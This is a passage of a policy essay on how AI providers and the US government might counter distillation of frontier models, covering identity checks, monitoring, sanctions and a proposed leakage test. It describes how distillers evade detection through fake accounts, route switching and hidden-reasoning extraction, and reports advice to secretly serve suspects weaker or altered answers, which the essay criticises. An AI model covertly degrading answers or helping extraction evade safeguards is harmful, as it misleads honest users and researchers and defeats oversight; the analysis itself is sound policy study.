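A strict identity check would exclude some honest people, such as those who lack the right documents or have reason to fear their own governments. The provider would also hold passport scans alongside people's private conversations, a combination that intelligence services would want to steal. The delay would burden small developers more than large companies, which already sign contracts under their own names. A provider could reduce all these problems by checking only accounts that send large volumes of requests or use the most capable models.

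Operators can get round identity checks by buying conversations from legitimate customers or setting up shell companies, but the checks still have a legal use. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) shows this for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under that law, but entering a part of a system that is closed to you can be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeal court upheld convictions of people who got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's credentials. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban may be in a similar position, so evading a real identity check may be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

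### Monitoring of volume and behaviour

According to Help Net Security, the agencies tell providers to watch for signs such as accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying data.

A company that leaves programming agents running overnight looks much the same, and so does a researcher who sends thousands of difficult questions to test a model's safety. Monitoring also requires the provider to analyse patterns across conversations that customers regard as confidential, although volume and timing can reveal a lot without anyone reading the text.

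Limits on volume make distillation more expensive by an amount providers can calculate. With a daily limit of 50 exchanges per account, Alibaba's reported peak traffic would have needed 60,000 accounts instead of 3,500, each with its own payment method and plausible identity. That is a real obstacle, but many programmers would also reach the limit by midday. Providers would probably have to let established customers exceed it, and distillers would then pay more for established accounts.

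### Sharing indicators between companies

A distiller who spreads requests over several American companies may look ordinary to each. The agencies therefore want companies to compare internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so through the Frontier Model Forum. But sharing remained limited in April because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

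Antitrust law is relevant because these companies are each other's main competitors. Just Security's contributor thinks courts would probably allow narrow sharing of security data, but only after examining each case, and cautious company lawyers will not want their companies to be the test case. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies in general terms about sharing cybersecurity information, and a 2015 law strengthened that protection. The contributor wants the same two steps for distillation. Sokhansanj also supports a targeted exemption.

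Customers could end up on a shared blacklist. If one company wrongly flags a start-up and the others act on the flag, the start-up loses access to every leading American model in a day, and the companies that cut it off may be the ones it hoped to compete with. Payment details and internet addresses are also personal data in many countries, and IAPS lists privacy law as a second barrier to sharing. An exemption could limit both risks by covering technical indicators but not customer lists or prices, and by requiring each company to make its own decision on each account. It should also let customers appeal, because a company that never learns why it lost access can't correct the mistake.

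### Altered and weaker answers for suspects

The agencies' most unusual advice is to deceive suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, they suggest limiting reasoning depth, varying the reasoning that leads to correct answers, making the style inconsistent, and switching suspects to a less capable model without telling them. They also mention differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to outputs. More noise makes extraction harder but also makes the answers less accurate.

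Any detector will flag some honest customers, and because distillers are rare, those customers can outnumber the distillers it catches. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, about the number Anthropic reported for Alibaba in June. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers. More than two thirds of the people receiving worse answers would be honest customers paying for better ones. If the false alarm rate were ten times lower, honest customers would still make up nearly a fifth of those affected.

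A banned customer knows to complain, but a customer secretly given a weakened model may rely on a wrong answer about a contract or a piece of medical software. The operators the weakening is aimed at are more likely to notice it. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese operators already run quality checks to detect countermeasures and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Experiments on altered reasoning have also found that a student model can recover much of the lost performance by giving useless examples less weight.

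Secretly weakening a model would also mislead safety researchers, whose tests would understate what the real model can do. The agencies advise telling researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. A provider can tell the evaluators it knows, but an independent researcher with an ordinary account looks like any other suspected distiller. A fairer rule would limit secret changes to accounts that the provider has linked to distillation through several kinds of evidence, and use visible measures, such as slower service, for the rest.

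### Restricted release

Interconnects argues that if distillation is an extreme risk, companies will offer their models only inside their own products. It adds that leading laboratories are unlikely to give up their APIs soon, because APIs are a basic part of their business. OpenAI's decision to sell its strongest cyber capabilities only to vetted organisations is a milder restriction.

Restricting access to a model is the only control here that can stop its distillation altogether, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. Independent researchers, small companies and most foreign customers lose the model, while a few approved firms gain an advantage that their competitors can't buy. Restricting access also conflicts with American policy, since Kratsios promised in NSTM-4 that the government would help companies make frontier AI "broadly accessible to users worldwide". A provider can reduce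 these drawbacks by restricting only particular skills, as OpenAI has done, although a model trained on the public model's related answers may still learn some of them.

### Theft, fraud or ordinary practice

The choice of controls depends partly on what distillers are supposed to have done wrong. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the term "distillation attack" will discredit a technique that academics and small companies use every day. Its author, Lambert, describes a developer who generates training data with a GPT model, uses it to train a small program that converts PDF files into clean text, and then trains a new language model on that text. It is hard to say whether the new model is distilled from GPT. Under H.R. 8283, a foreign developer would need an answer, because the bill covers unauthorised extraction to "develop, train, or improve" another model.

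Lambert notes that companies have rarely enforced their bans on training with their models' outputs. Nvidia's open Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk at a 2026 trial whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". Lambert would call the conduct of the accused Chinese laboratories jailbreaking or abuse, because it differs in how they got the data.

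Sokhansanj reaches a similar conclusion from the law. Distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and American copyright doesn't protect text that an AI writes without enough human authorship. Patent law doesn't fit well either. He wants the government to pursue people who use false accounts or otherwise get around access controls. He opposes any new property right in a model's outputs because it would let companies that trained their models on other people's writing stop others from training on those outputs.

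In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. A month later, Panfilov and colleagues published their recovery of such reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since described campaigns to extract it. Companies go to some trouble to keep that reasoning secret, so by Sokhansanj's test they now have a better claim against anyone who took it. The claim against someone who collected only ordinary answers is as weak as before. IAPS wants Congress to treat all extraction attacks by entities of concern as connected to trade secret theft, which would remove that distinction.

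A policy aimed only at fraud could also miss the sale of recorded conversations, because the customers whose conversations SenseTime reportedly bought may have had genuine accounts. Rules on what resellers and applications may do with recorded conversations would cover such sales and protect the customers. None of the American texts on distillation contains such a rule.

### Sanctions

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences will not be enough, because companies that distill face almost no penalty when a provider catches them. Its plan has three phases. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The President would then create a sanctions programme that could bar American cloud companies from selling the three laboratories computing for training, and could freeze the assets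 of individual executives and proxy operators. The government would sanction the laboratories themselves only if they kept distilling. At each phase, it would tell them what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

Zhipu's case is a useful but imperfect test of the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, well over a year before the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to it, so listing alone evidently didn't stop it. However, the department listed Zhipu for helping to modernise the Chinese military and never offered to remove it if it stopped distilling. The case still suggests that any deterrent effect would have to come from the later phases, which would burden everyone else the most.

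The plan acknowledges that those phases carry risks. China could restrict exports of rare earth elements, which the United States cannot yet process in quantity. American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face questions about whether they could continue, and cloud providers would have to screen their customers. Lambert fears that such measures would drive Chinese open models out of American universities and small companies, which have no immediate substitute, while the Chinese companies kept distilling. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or diplomacy than as a way to stop distillation.

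Lin's report suggests that restrictions on the interface and on chips would affect Chinese laboratories at different times. It quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects measures against distillation to affect some laboratories sooner, because they use American models' answers in the later training that produces intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing would hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Someone close to Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. No comparable estimate exists for losing access to American models' answers.

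### Washington's motives

Many in China see these measures as industrial policy. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies have spent billions on models that competitors can nearly match at low cost, and want the government to protect that investment. It notes that the House committee approved H.R. 8283 on the same day as bills on chip exports, and that the State Department then told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with foreign governments. In Fudan's view, officials keep the definition of distillation vague so they can present Chinese progress as stolen.

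The commentary also accuses Washington of double standards. American researchers built early models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on outputs from OpenAI's models, and the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example has the same weakness as the charge against Thinking Machines, since Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. The point about American researchers is stronger, and H.R. 8283 supports it further by penalising only foreigners for conduct that American companies admit to. Just Security answers that the government has an interest in keeping capabilities out of Chinese military systems whether or not American companies are innocent, and that authors whose books American companies copied can sue in American courts.

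Fudan's account has its own bias, since a Shanghai university has little reason to play down Chinese innovation. Doubts about motives don't show whether the accused companies used false accounts, but they do affect how other governments will respond when American diplomats ask for help. Those governments would be easier to persuade if the evidence were public. The assessments required by H.R. 8283 could make some of it public, although the bill lets officials keep part of each report classified.

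Fudan expects restrictions to raise Chinese developers' costs at first and then speed up their own research. *The distillation panic* reports Kevin Xu's similar suggestion that distillation is a crutch and that taking it away could make Chinese laboratories stronger in the long run. If they are right, guarding the interface gives American companies and the government more time, and its value depends on how they use it.

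### A leakage test

Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before Congress takes drastic action. Laboratory frameworks could require a similar test without waiting for Congress. Before releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold, the company would collect answers that an ordinary customer could buy, train a student model on them, and measure the student's dangerous capabilities. It would compare that student with an identical one trained on an open-weight model's answers, as in the matched training runs proposed earlier.

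The test could use RAND's idea of grading by budget. The company would report what a distiller could gain with $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million of queries, as a security team reports which attackers its defences can stop. If the distiller's model gained little more than it would from an open model, ordinary monitoring would be enough. A much larger gain would justify stricter identity checks or selling the skill only to vetted customers.

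An outside body would have to run or check the test, because a company that wants to launch has an incentive to train a weak student model. Even a careful test would give only a lower bound, since a rival may have a better base model or method than the tester. The full results should stay private, because they would show distillers which questions are most useful for training.
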